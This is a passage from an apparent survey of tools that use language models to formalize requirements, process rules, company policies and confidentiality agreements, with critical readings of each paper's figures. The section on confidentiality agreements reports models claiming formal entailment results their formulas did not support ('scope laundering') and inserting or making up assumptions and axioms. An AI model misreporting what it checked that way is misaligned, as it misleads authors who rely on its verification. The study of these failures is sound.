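The system first looks for missing information. Fang and colleagues call this vagueness, but it covers any missing time, number or logical connection, not just words with borderline cases. A model trained to spot such gaps reports that a number is missing, and a second model asks, "What specific value should signal x₂ decrease?" The user answers 0.5. The system adds this to the sentence, checks it again and moves on to ambiguity:

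1. A classifier marks the sentence as ambiguous.
2. GPT-4o translates the sentence several times, at a high sampling temperature, to get a set of candidate formulas.
3. It translates each candidate back into English, with fixed wording for the symbols so that differences in style don't obscure differences in meaning.
4. It compares these versions with the original sentence and reports where they diverge.
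5. It turns the report into a question, in this case about when "the next 30 seconds" begins.
6. The user answers "the first time", and the system adds "starting from the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2". The classifier then checks the new sentence, and the steps repeat if it is still ambiguous.

If an answer doesn't settle the point, the system asks the user to restate it. The user can also reply that nothing is unclear, and the system then accepts the sentence unchanged.

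The third step greatly improved GPT-4o's questions. Three raters experienced in the logic judged whether each question identified the unclear part of a requirement. They approved 94.6% of the questions based on back-translations, 67.1% of those based on comparing the formulas directly, and 45.6% of those from an ordinary prompt with examples. About three candidates were enough, and adding more eventually made the questions worse. The test requirements came from AmbiEval, a collection in which GPT-4o had added defects to clear sentences. Naturally occurring defects may be harder to find.

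For the example, ClarifySTL ends with this formula:

♢[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → □[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The formula does not express the user's second answer. Under Fang and colleagues' definitions, both halves count time from the start of the recording, so □[0,30] covers the first 30 seconds no matter when x₁ rises. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula requires x₂ to have been below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds but puts no limit on it between 100 and 130 seconds. A closer formula is □[10,150](x₁ > 0.2 → □[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)), which starts the 30 seconds when x₁ exceeds 0.2, although it does so every time and not just the first.

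The formula may also misstate the first answer. In the revised sentence, x₂ decreases "0.5", but the formula requires x₂ to be below 0.5. A signal that falls from 2.0 to 1.2 has decreased by more than 0.5 but is not below 0.5. This confusion is possible because "what specific value" in the question can mean either how far the signal should fall or what level it should reach, and "0.5" could answer either.

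These may be slips in an illustration, but the user confirms only the reworded sentence. The formula comes afterward, and no step in the procedure translates it back for the user to check.

### Accuracy with and without questions

Fang and colleagues tested ClarifySTL on two collections of requirements with reference formulas. In DeepSTL, a program generated the formulas and produced the English from templates. STL-DivEn began with 120 handwritten pairs, which language models expanded and people checked. Of the 16 rival methods, 11 translate directly. The other five are general-purpose models that follow ClarifySTL's two stages but use a single ordinary prompt to find defects and write questions.

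The main measure, formula accuracy, is the share of symbols in the reference formula that the generated formula matches at the same position. A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean 67% of the formulas are right. The second measure is how often the two formulas have the same result on sample traces.

| Method | DeepSTL: formula accuracy | DeepSTL: same verdict | STL-DivEn: formula accuracy | STL-DivEn: same verdict |
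|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifySTL | 67.1% | 82.7% | 70.7% | 84.9% |
| KGST, the best method without questions | 52.8% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 73.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, direct | 40.1% | 58.4% | 55.4% | 71.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with questions | 45.7% | 63.2% | 54.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 30.8% | 47.8% | 55.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o, with questions | 34.9% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 67.5% |

ClarifySTL leads KGST by about 14 points of formula accuracy on both collections (the paper's abstract gives slightly smaller gains than its results table). The five general-purpose models offer a more direct test of the effect of questions, because each translated the requirements both with and without them. With questions, all five gained 4 to 6 points on DeepSTL but lost 1 to 3 points on STL-DivEn. Fang and colleagues conclude that interactive methods do better than direct ones, but for these models that is true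 only on DeepSTL.

Poor detection is a likely reason. On AmbiEval, the general-purpose models correctly classified between 43% and 55% of requirements as ambiguous or unambiguous, which is close to chance. ClarifySTL's trained classifier reached 93.1%, though it had learned from defects planted in the same way as those in the test. A model that questions a clear sentence and then rewrites it can make it worse.

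Fang and colleagues recruited ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic to answer ClarifySTL's questions, with three of them answering for each defective requirement. After they answered, between 91.5% and 98.4% of the formulas were correct, depending on the collection and the type of defect. Answers from different participants led to matching formulas 87.2% of the time.

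However, these participants had not written the requirements. Their agreement is surprising where a number was missing, since someone who didn't write a rule can't normally know what threshold its author intended. They may have seen the intended values or inferred them, but the paper doesn't explain where their answers came from. The experiment is good evidence that specialists can understand the questions and give usable answers, but much weaker evidence about engineers who don't know the logic or authors who have never decided the point.

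### Models told to ask

In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models ask questions when instructed to. Process discovery uses an organization's computer logs to reconstruct how it works. In this system, a language model turns an expert's description of the work into rules, using eight fixed templates. For example, Response(a, b) means that whenever a happens, b happens later, and Precedence(a, b) means that b happens only if a came first.

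Norouzifar and colleagues wrote 12 deliberately unclear sentences about loans, farm subsidies and insurance claims, and gave them to seven models. They sorted the replies into relevant questions, irrelevant questions, rules produced without a question, and empty lists of rules. They published the results as a color-coded grid without percentages, and summarized the ranking in words:

- OpenAI's o3 did best. In nearly every case it asked a relevant question or held back from producing rules.
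- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came next, but asked appropriate questions only occasionally.
- DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4.1 Nano did worst, consistently producing rules without asking anything.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner fell between the Gemini models and the last two. With only 12 sentences, one reply changes a model's share by about eight percentage points. All seven models are now more than a year old.

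Several of the sentences are also not ambiguous in the sense used here. "Validating an application occurs at most two times" has one clear meaning, but the templates can't express "at most two". In another sentence, making a decision and revoking it "can sometimes coexist". This forbids nothing, so an empty list of rules is arguably the right response.

The sentence "Receiving an objection can occur a maximum of once" is ambiguous because the insurance log has two kinds of objection. If the limit applies to each kind separately, a claim can have one of each. If it applies to the total, the rules must also forbid both kinds from occurring in the same claim. Unless the author specifies which limit applies, the model's formalization will set this policy for the insurer.

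Norouzifar and colleagues also had o3 question a real expert at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, who had described its claims process in a paragraph. The agency can block a claim in three ways, the third being for missing information such as a wrong bank account number. Before writing any rules, o3 asked six questions, including these four:

| Question | Expert's answer | Effect on the rules |
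|---|---|---|
| Must the agency always lift the third kind of block? | No, a case can end while blocked | The rules require a block before an unblocking, but no unblocking after a block |
| Which of the two objection steps comes after a payment? | The first | That objection requires an earlier payment |
| If the agency rejects a claim after the second kind of block, must there have been no payment before? | Yes | No rejection can follow a payment order or a payment |
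| Can "one to three payments" become "at least one"? | Yes | The upper limit of three disappears |

Another question exposed an error, because the expert had mentioned a step that didn't exist.

The 18 resulting rules did little to improve the reconstructed process, partly because the program that drew it couldn't enforce some of them. After the expert objected to parts of the diagram, o3 added six more rules. Three of these follow from the others. For instance, one forbids rejecting a claim with the first kind of block, but the earlier rules already required such a claim to be corrected, unblocked and accepted, and forbade both accepting and rejecting the same claim.

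The expert's paragraph had not mentioned the other three, and o3 had not asked about them. A claim can have at most one withdrawal and one repayment, and a payment order must precede any payment. Questions about the wording of a description are unlikely to uncover rules that it leaves out, but an expert may notice a missing rule when shown a process that breaks it.

### Models left to decide for themselves

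Models rarely ask clarifying questions unless instructed to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One of the paper's examples of ambiguity is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models first answered the questions and then, in a separate test, judged whether each was ambiguous. The table gives the results for five of the models.

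| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions where it asked for clarification | Clear questions where it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
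| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models detect ambiguity but don't show that they do. However, GPT-4o also judged most of the clear questions ambiguous (second column of figures), which weakens the claim that models detect ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

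The second half of the claim is better supported, although a reply that listed several answers without asking anything would also have counted as a direct answer. Most of the models asked questions even less often when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages. The ten models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The results also may not apply to rules, which differ from factual questions.

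A model may also fail to ask because it has only one reading available. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes the ambiguity of a question (*world ambiguity*) from the part of it that a particular model can detect (*model ambiguity*). For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has at least two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has information about only the later film can give only Johansson.

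Tang and colleagues estimate which answers a model has available by asking it for all plausible answers, having it write a more specific question for each, and then having it answer those questions afresh. They keep an answer if the model reliably returns to it. The model should then abstain if no answers are left, answer if there is one, and ask for clarification if there are several. On 1,000 ambiguous questions, the method recovered the exact set of answers available to GPT-5.5 only 19.9% of the time, though errors in the reference answers probably lowered the score.

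This policy is reasonable for a trivia question but risky for a rule. In the repeated connections case, it would have had DeepSeek-V3 go ahead with the wrong reading, because the model produced no other. An instruction to ask about ambiguity can't help when the model misses the other reading.

### What makes a question useful

Like a distinguishing situation, a useful question about a rule has possible answers that select different formulas.

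Tang and colleagues define a clarification as a more specific version of the original question and set three conditions for it. It must have exactly one answer, that answer must be a correct answer to the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer count as one. The same conditions can be used to check the options offered to a rule's author, with the formula in place of the answer. Each option should have one reading, the original sentence should support that reading, and options with logically equivalent formulas should be merged. "Decrease 0.5" fails the first condition because the number can be the amount of the decrease or the level reached. It would have been better to ask whether a fall from 2.0 to 1.2 is enough.

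A yes-or-no question divides the candidate readings into two groups, so telling four readings apart takes at least two questions. Each of the three traces given earlier for the brake requirement separates one reading from the other three, so an author may have to judge all three traces. The following trace is a more efficient first question. As before, its last moment repeats forever.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
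|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | on | off | off | on | on |
| Autopilot | off | off | on | off | off |

The "while" and "next" readings allow this trace, and the "until" and "for good" readings rule it out. In either case, one of the earlier traces can distinguish the two remaining readings, so two questions are enough. But this trace is harder to judge because it raises two issues. The autopilot comes back on after the brake is released, and the second time the pilot never releases the brake. An author who rejects the trace could be objecting to either. Three simple questions may take less effort than two complicated ones and produce fewer mistaken answers.

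### The author's time and the cost of a guess

Let *p* be the probability that a system would guess the wrong reading, *L* the loss from that mistake and *b* the burden of asking. If the author's answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *b*. Suppose a question takes the author two minutes and a wrong formula takes an eight-hour day to find and repair. Asking is then worthwhile if the guess would be wrong more than once in 240 times. For a dialysis machine, *L* also includes harm to patients, so almost any real doubt justifies a question. For "Who played Annie?", a reply that names the actress in each film is less trouble for the user than a question would be.

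On DeepSTL, ClarifySTL needed an average of 3.7 rounds of questions per requirement. At that rate, the 64 hemodialysis requirements would take about 237 rounds, or 44 if the system asked only about the 12 that VERIMED flagged. When Fang and colleagues replaced either of the specialized question-writing steps with an ordinary prompt, the average rose to 6.0 or more and accuracy fell, which they attribute partly to less accurate replies. Badly aimed questions therefore take more time and produce worse answers, and an author who gets a series of pointless ones may well stop reading them carefully.

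ClarifySTL seems to limit this problem. When Fang and colleagues gave 50 unambiguous requirements to the part of the system that writes questions about ambiguity, GPT-4o generated no questions. Much of the improvement also comes in the first round of clarification, after which accuracy is already 84.3%. A system could use that round to ask about the differences with the most serious consequences, and record its assumptions about the rest for the author to review later.

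An author who answers a question about an ambiguity while writing a rule has to answer it only once, whereas users of a system that requests clarification each time it applies the rule have to answer repeatedly. A guess made without asking the author affects every case where the readings differ, until somebody notices.

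## Company policies in Amazon's automated reasoning service

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), turns a company's policy into logic and uses a solver to check a chatbot's answers against it. AWS released it to customers in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, its platform for building applications on language models. The service has to deal with ambiguity in both the policy and the questions people ask about it. If an employee asks about parental leave, for example, the policy's author has to settle any ambiguity in the leave policy, but only the employee can clarify an ambiguous question.

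### From a handbook to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service works. The policy author uploads a document, such as an employee handbook. The service splits it into passages, and a language model translates each passage into rules and variables. Each variable has a type (true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one value from a fixed list) and a description in English.

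In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, one such rule is:

(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

This notation puts each operator first. The rule means that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, they are eligible for parental leave. The author can also read the rules as "if … then" sentences, which a template produces without a language model.

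Now a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot tells her that she is eligible. Language models translate this exchange into the policy's variables. The facts are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver then checks the claim, with one of these results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | the rules and the facts guarantee the claim |
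| INVALID | the rules and the facts rule the claim out |
| SATISFIABLE | the claim could be true or false, depending on facts that nobody has given |
| IMPOSSIBLE | the facts contradict each other or the rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | the translations of the exchange don't agree well enough |

The service has two further results, one for text that the variables can't express and one for text that is too complex. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service returns its result without blocking anything. The company's application can then send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. A VALID result covers only what the variables express. For example, if a student requests an extension with a fake doctor's note, the solver may find the request VALID because no variable records whether a note is fake.

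### Translations that disagree

VERIMED had one model translate a requirement repeatedly, while AWS has several models translate the question and answer. Bayless and colleagues' version uses three models. The confidence of a translation is the share of models that support it, and the company sets the minimum confidence it requires.

A vague variable description can make two translations plausible. Suppose the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked." A full-time employee writes that she has been with the company for two years, and the chatbot tells her that she can take parental leave. One model might set tenureMonths to 24 and another might set it to 2. With 24, the rule guarantees her leave. With 2, the rule doesn't apply, and the claim could be true or false. If two of the three models choose 24, AWS's documented procedure gives these results:

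| Threshold | Translation with 24 (confidence 2/3) | Translation with 2 (confidence 1/3) | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | below the threshold | below the threshold | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| 0.5 | VALID | below the threshold | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| 0.3 | VALID | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |

The overall result is the most severe individual result, and AWS ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as the most severe. At a threshold of 0.5, the application therefore receives both a verdict and an ambiguity warning for the same exchange.

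The warning gives up to two competing translations and up to two situations that distinguish them, but no verdict. Here the author can see that one translation uses 2 and another uses 24, and can add to the description that the unit is months and that two years means 24. AWS recommends this kind of fix over lowering the threshold, which lets more wrong translations through.

AWS describes the confidence score as the share of models with equivalent interpretations, but the procedure in Bayless and colleagues' paper counts a translation as support for any other that it implies. If one model records that the employee is full-time with 24 months of service, its translation claims that a full-time employee with that much service can take leave. If another model records only that she is full-time, its translation claims that any full-time employee can. The second claim implies the first, so the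 second translation supports the first, but the first doesn't support the second. A translation can therefore reach full confidence even though another model missed one of its facts.

### Unclear questions and unclear policies

AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives "Can they take leave?" as an example of an unclear question. If the chatbot answers yes, one model might interpret "they" as full-time employees and another as part-time employees. A better variable description can't resolve this, so the application should ask the user who "they" are. If all the models leave the employment status open, their interpretations match and the solver returns SATISFIABLE, with one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. The application can then ask the user the same question.

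TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS can also come from a defect in the policy's variables. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a policy with two variables for length of employment, tenureMonths and monthsOfService. One model records "2 years of service" under the first, and another records it under the second. The employee's question is clear, so asking her to rephrase it wouldn't help. Somebody has to compare the translations to find out whether the user or the policy author should fix the problem.

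The service is much less likely to detect an ambiguity in the policy document, because Bayless and colleagues describe repeated translation only for questions and answers. Suppose the bank uploads its disclosure rule. The model that translates the document must choose whether every disclosure needs a log entry (the log-always reading) or only those that rely on a supervisor's approval (the lenient reading). Later, an agent asks whether she may read out the balance to a verified caller when nobody has logged the request, and the chatbot says yes. All three models can translate this exchange the same way, with a confidence of 1.0. If the exception grants permission, the answer is VALID on the lenient reading and INVALID on the log-always reading. The bank receives no warning in either case that its rule has two readings.

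Allen's distinction between "if" and "if and only if" can be lost in the same way. In another AWS example, the policy gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and a chatbot tells someone with three months that he qualifies. AWS gives the result as INVALID. But the policy as written doesn't mention shorter service, so a literal translation would give SATISFIABLE. INVALID requires another rule that denies leave to anyone with less than a year. Most employers would probably want that rule, but some might grant leave on other grounds.

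The main example in Bayless and colleagues' paper also seems to contain an undetected ambiguity. A park offers seniors a discount and sells 60-cent credits, each worth a dollar toward admission. Using credits reduces the discount. A 10% tax "applies to the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The service finds a way for her to get in. Admission costs $38.13 with the smaller discount, so she buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.13 in cash. The tax on what she has spent brings the total to $35.34.

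Bayless and colleagues report that two Claude models wrongly accepted the chatbot's "no", but "the final expense" could also mean the price of admission. With tax charged on $38.13, her total would be $35.94, compared with $35.75 without credits. On that reading, the chatbot is right if she uses every credit she buys. The service's confidence of 1.0 in its translation of the exchange did not reveal the ambiguity, because the ambiguity was in the policy.

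The solver is better at finding contradictions. Bayless and colleagues formalized the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, which first denies refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The first set of formal rules didn't connect the exceptions to the general rule, so when asked about a passenger who was refused boarding, the solver returned IMPOSSIBLE and the two conflicting rules.

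Other problems in the same policy required a human decision. A passenger "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but the text doesn't specify whether this applies only to passengers who decided not to travel. It also doesn't specify what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Bayless and colleagues argue that only people with the authority to interpret the policy can decide such points.

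Tests can show the author some of these decisions. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes how the service generates scenarios from the formal rules for the author to mark as possible or not. But the solver works from only one version of each rule, so the bank's generated scenarios may not include the verified caller with no log entry.

### What the author approves

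In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced two ways to have the service propose repairs. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* works through an example of each.

Iterative refinement changes the rules. The author supplies one to five source documents, at least one test with its expected result and, optionally, an instruction in English. The service tries changes and checks them against the tests. The other workflow, ambiguous variable refinement, rewrites variable descriptions and merges overlapping variables. It needs no source documents or tests.

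In both cases the author sees the proposed changes to rules, variables and types, and the result of each saved test before and after those changes. The draft policy doesn't change until the author accepts them. This gives the author more control than VERIMED, where the model chose the new wording on its own, but the author still has to notice what a proposal changes.

In AWS's example of iterative refinement, a policy wrongly gives parental leave to a part-time employee with eight months of service, because one rule grants leave to anyone with at least six months. The policy's author asks for a rule that excludes part-time employees. The service adds it and deletes the six-month rule, and all four saved tests pass. But unless another rule grants leave to full-time employees, the policy no longer guarantees it to anyone. A narrower repair would have limited the six-month rule to employees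 who aren't part-time.

An author who reads the list of changes can see the deletion, but AWS advises authors to trust the test results over that list. It also recommends comparing the policy with its source document after accepting a change, using a report that scores how fully and accurately the rules cover the document. This comparison might reveal the missing rule. Greenlight, a newer AWS service that sets rules for AI agents, shows which recorded actions a proposed change would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

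AWS illustrates ambiguous variables with tenureMonths and monthsOfService, which overlap. The service proposes deleting the second and describing the first as the number of months that the employee "has been continuously employed". Neither old description mentioned continuous employment. An employee who worked for ten months, left, and came back five months ago has 15 months of service in total but only five continuous months, so a 12-month requirement would exclude her under the new description. Whoever accepts that description is therefore also deciding who gets leave, although AWS presents the workflow as a repair to language.

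### The cost of a strict threshold

Bayless and colleagues tested the service on 522 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these answers, 349 were correct. The team made most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or changing "yes" to "no". Nobody reviewed the formal policies before the test. The results table contains three times as many decisions as there were answers, presumably because the team ran each example three times.

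| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,047) | Other answers approved (of 519) | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 163 (15.6%) | 13 | 99.2% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 213 (20.3%) | 21 | 98.7% |
| One translation | 332 (31.7%) | 22 | 98.6% |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 304 (29.0%) | 26 | 98.3% |
| RefChecker, a fact-checking tool | 917 (87.6%) | 245 | 84.4% |

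With the strictest threshold, the service failed to approve 884 of 1,047 correct answers. Bayless and colleagues count every result other than VALID as a failure to approve, so it is unclear how many of the 884 were TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and how many the service wrongly rejected. They consider these failures acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than sending a correct answer to a person for review.

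The paper's measure of soundness makes the benefit of requiring translations to agree look larger than it is. The measure is the share of all decisions that are *not* wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. Of the answers approved under the strictest setting, 13 of 176 (7.4%) were wrong, compared with 22 of 354 (6.2%) with a single translation. Requiring agreement halved the number of approvals without making them more reliable. One possible reason is that agreement on how to translate the question can't correct a mistake in the policy's rules.

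Human review of the rules may help more. On the Ryanair policy, the service at first approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 other answers. After people spent several hours revising the rules, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. The test was small, and only about a third of its questions were new to the people revising the rules.

In another experiment, on policies from six businesses, a language model used the service's feedback to revise its answers. After three rounds, the share of answers the service labeled VALID had risen from 10.8% to 43.9%. The feedback was less effective for answers with ambiguous translations. Bayless and colleagues examined those cases and found that the policy's variables needed fixing, not the answers.

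### The claim of up to 99% accuracy

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". Its post on refinement defines this as the rate of correct findings when the translation into logic is unambiguous. If the models translate an exchange differently from one another, it therefore doesn't count against the figure. The 2025 announcement gives neither a test set nor a sample size.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) words the claim as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which a customer could easily take to mean that the service confirms nearly every correct answer. In Bayless and colleagues' main test, it confirmed between 15.6% and 31.7% of correct answers, depending on the setting. This confirmation rate is a different measure from the claimed accuracy, and a company needs it to estimate how many answers its staff will have to review.

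AWS's definition also doesn't specify whether a finding's correctness is judged against the formal rules or against what the policy author meant. If it's judged against the formal rules, the bank's chatbot could score 99% while applying a reading of the disclosure rule that the bank never chose.

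## Confidentiality agreements and the assumptions readers add

Even when a sentence has only one reading, people can draw a conclusion from it that depends on an unwritten assumption. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) looked for such assumptions in confidentiality agreements, in which companies promise to protect information they receive from each other. They relabeled examples from an existing collection according to what the text strictly guarantees, then compared language models with a solver on the new labels.

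*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) pairs 607 real confidentiality agreements with the same 17 statements, one of which is that some obligations may survive termination. For each pair, annotators decided whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

### The test for strict entailment

Let P be a passage from an agreement and H a statement about it. P *entails* H if H is true in every possible situation in which P is true. A solver can test this by searching for counterexamples:

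- If no situation satisfies P ∧ ¬H, then P entails H.
- If no situation satisfies P ∧ H, then P contradicts H.
- In all other cases, H is neutral. P may be about something else, or it may support H only with the help of an extra assumption.

One clause in the collection allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to test is that the recipient may not use it for anything except "the purposes stated in the Agreement". Let U(x) mean that the recipient may use the information for purpose x, D(x) that the other party disclosed it for purpose x, and S(x) that the agreement states purpose x.

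- P: ∀x (U(x) → D(x))
- H: ∀x (U(x) → S(x))

Suppose a manufacturer and a design firm sign an agreement that mentions only a joint bid for a contract. The manufacturer later gives the design firm its cost figures so that the firm can decide whether to buy one of the manufacturer's factories. If the firm may use the figures to value the factory, P is true because the firm received them for that purpose, but H is false because the agreement doesn't mention a factory. P therefore doesn't entail H. It doesn't contradict H either, since both are true if the manufacturer discloses the figures only for the bid.

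The missing assumption is ∀x (D(x) → S(x)), meaning that the agreement states every purpose for which anyone discloses information. Adding it to P removes the counterexample, and H follows. The factory example also raises a concrete question for the drafter, as a distinguishing situation does, but it separates a rule from a conclusion that people draw from it.

### What changed under the strict test

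Wang and colleagues changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. Their table gives the changes and the new totals, and the other figures below follow by subtraction.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now contradiction | Now neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 138 | 1 | 71 | 210 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 47 | 18 | 66 |
| Neutral | 14 | 4 | 206 | 224 |
| Total | 153 | 52 | 295 | 500 |

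The paper's text gives the number of relabeled examples as 400, but the totals in its table add up to 500. The larger number is probably right. Wang and colleagues later added examples where they supplied the missing assumption, bringing the total to 610. They report that always answering "neutral" would be correct 48% of the time, which fits 295 neutral examples out of 610.

On these figures, about a third of the statements that the original annotators considered supported (71 of 210) need an assumption that the passage doesn't contain. A stricter standard can only move labels to neutral, so the other 20 changes must reflect mistakes or disagreements about what the text means.

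Two annotators applying the strict test agreed on 81% of the examples, with a κ of 0.627 (κ measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mostly over whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and a logician made the final decision. The annotators differed from each other (19%) nearly as often as the new labels differ from the old ones (22%). Most of the label changes are in the same direction, which suggests a real difference between the two standards, but its exact size is uncertain.

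Some of the 89 labels may also have changed because of missing context. Koreeda and Manning labeled each statement against a whole agreement, while the examples Wang and colleagues print are single passages. Koreeda and Manning describe a clause that gives access only to the recipient's "Representatives". The clause allows sharing with outsiders if the definition of that term, possibly pages away, includes outsiders such as professional advisers. The purpose clause could likewise come from an agreement that states its purpose in the opening paragraph.

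Reading a passage alone can also make a conclusion look safer than it is, because another part of the agreement may make an exception to the general rule the passage states. Koreeda and Manning found such exceptions in 7% of the pairs they checked for them.

### How much background the strict test allows

Entailment between formulas is exact, but someone still has to decide which facts about words the formulas include. One agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues judge that this doesn't entail that confidential information may include spoken information, because one would have to assume that speech is a way of disclosing something. Most people would consider that assumption part of the meaning of "disclose".

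Wang and colleagues are less strict in another example. A recipient must return all tangible information and destroy whatever it holds electronically, and they treat this as contradicting the statement that the recipient may retain some information. This contradiction also depends on an assumption, that all the information is tangible or electronic, since the recipient may have only heard some of it in a meeting.

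Their annotation guideline has a similar problem. Under it, "The company may disclose confidential information to affiliates" doesn't entail "The company may disclose confidential information." That is correct if the second sentence means disclosure to anyone at all, but wrong if it means disclosure to at least one recipient. Annotators were therefore also choosing between readings of the second sentence, and the label doesn't show which reading they chose.

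### Models that add assumptions and a solver that doesn't

Wang and colleagues tested five models in several ways, three of which appear below. In the first, the model read the annotation guideline and answered directly. In the second, it translated P and H into logic and then had to report what a solver would return. In the third, an actual solver, Z3, checked the model's formulas. The error columns give percentages of all examples.

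| Model | Method | Correct | Neutral marked as entailment | Entailment marked as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | direct answer | 63.1% | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | model reports a formal result | 83.0% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | solver | 74.5% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | direct answer | 66.0% | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | model reports a formal result | 65.3% | 7.4% | 17.9% |
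| GPT-OSS-120B | solver | 60.3% | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | direct answer | 68.4% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | model reports a formal result | 64.2% | 2.9% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | solver | 45.3% | 1.1% | 21.5% |

When Claude answered directly, it treated a neutral statement as entailed eight times as often as it treated an entailed statement as neutral. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to models adding assumptions that the text doesn't state. The solver tended to make the opposite mistake, because it can't use a premise that is missing from the formulas.

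The solver's low accuracy is only partly due to caution. Examples still without usable code after three rounds of repairs also count as errors, and these made up 23.6% of the total for DeepSeek and 6.1% for GPT-OSS.

Claude's solver figures are also inconsistent. The mistakes the paper lists for it add up to 12%, which would mean an accuracy of 88%, not 74.5%. Unusable code can't explain the difference, because none of Claude's code was unusable after repairs. If 88% is right, the solver did better than Claude's own reports of formal results, which would reverse the paper's ranking for its most accurate model.

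Those reports were often unreliable. Models reported that a statement was entailed or contradicted when the solver returned "neutral" for their formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and found it at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% when Qwen's unusable code is excluded). They conclude that the models reasoned informally and presented the answer as a formal result. The mismatch doesn't prove this, since a model may have tried to work through the formulas and made a mistake. Either way, a policy author who reads that a model has "checked" a rule with logic should find out whether a solver ran.

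### When the translation contains the assumption

A solver can't reveal a missing assumption if the model has already put it into the formulas. Suppose a model translates the purpose clause and adds an unflagged assumption that the agreement states every purpose of disclosure. The solver then correctly reports that H follows. The drafter concludes that the agreement limits use to its stated purposes, and never finds out about the factory.

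In the experiment, a model added permissions and obligations that outlast the agreement when it formalized a clause that only required the parties to return materials on request. The instructions may have encouraged such additions, because they required models to write down assumptions from the contract's context. When models received these instructions but answered directly, all five marked neutral statements as entailed more often than they did with the guideline alone. For Claude, the rate rose from 20.3% to 28.9%.

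Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found related errors on 303 logic problems. GPT-5 sometimes made up axioms, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in ways the study's checks didn't catch. The researchers saw no systematic attempt to exploit the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation.

A simple precaution is to keep the author's text separate from the background assumptions. VERIMED did this with its set C, and *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines background knowledge as a separate, optional input to the task. *VeriCoT* (2025), a system for checking a model's reasoning, lists the premises it adds so that users can inspect them. An author can then accept the conclusion drawn from the purpose clause, reject the assumption behind it, or write the assumption into the agreement.

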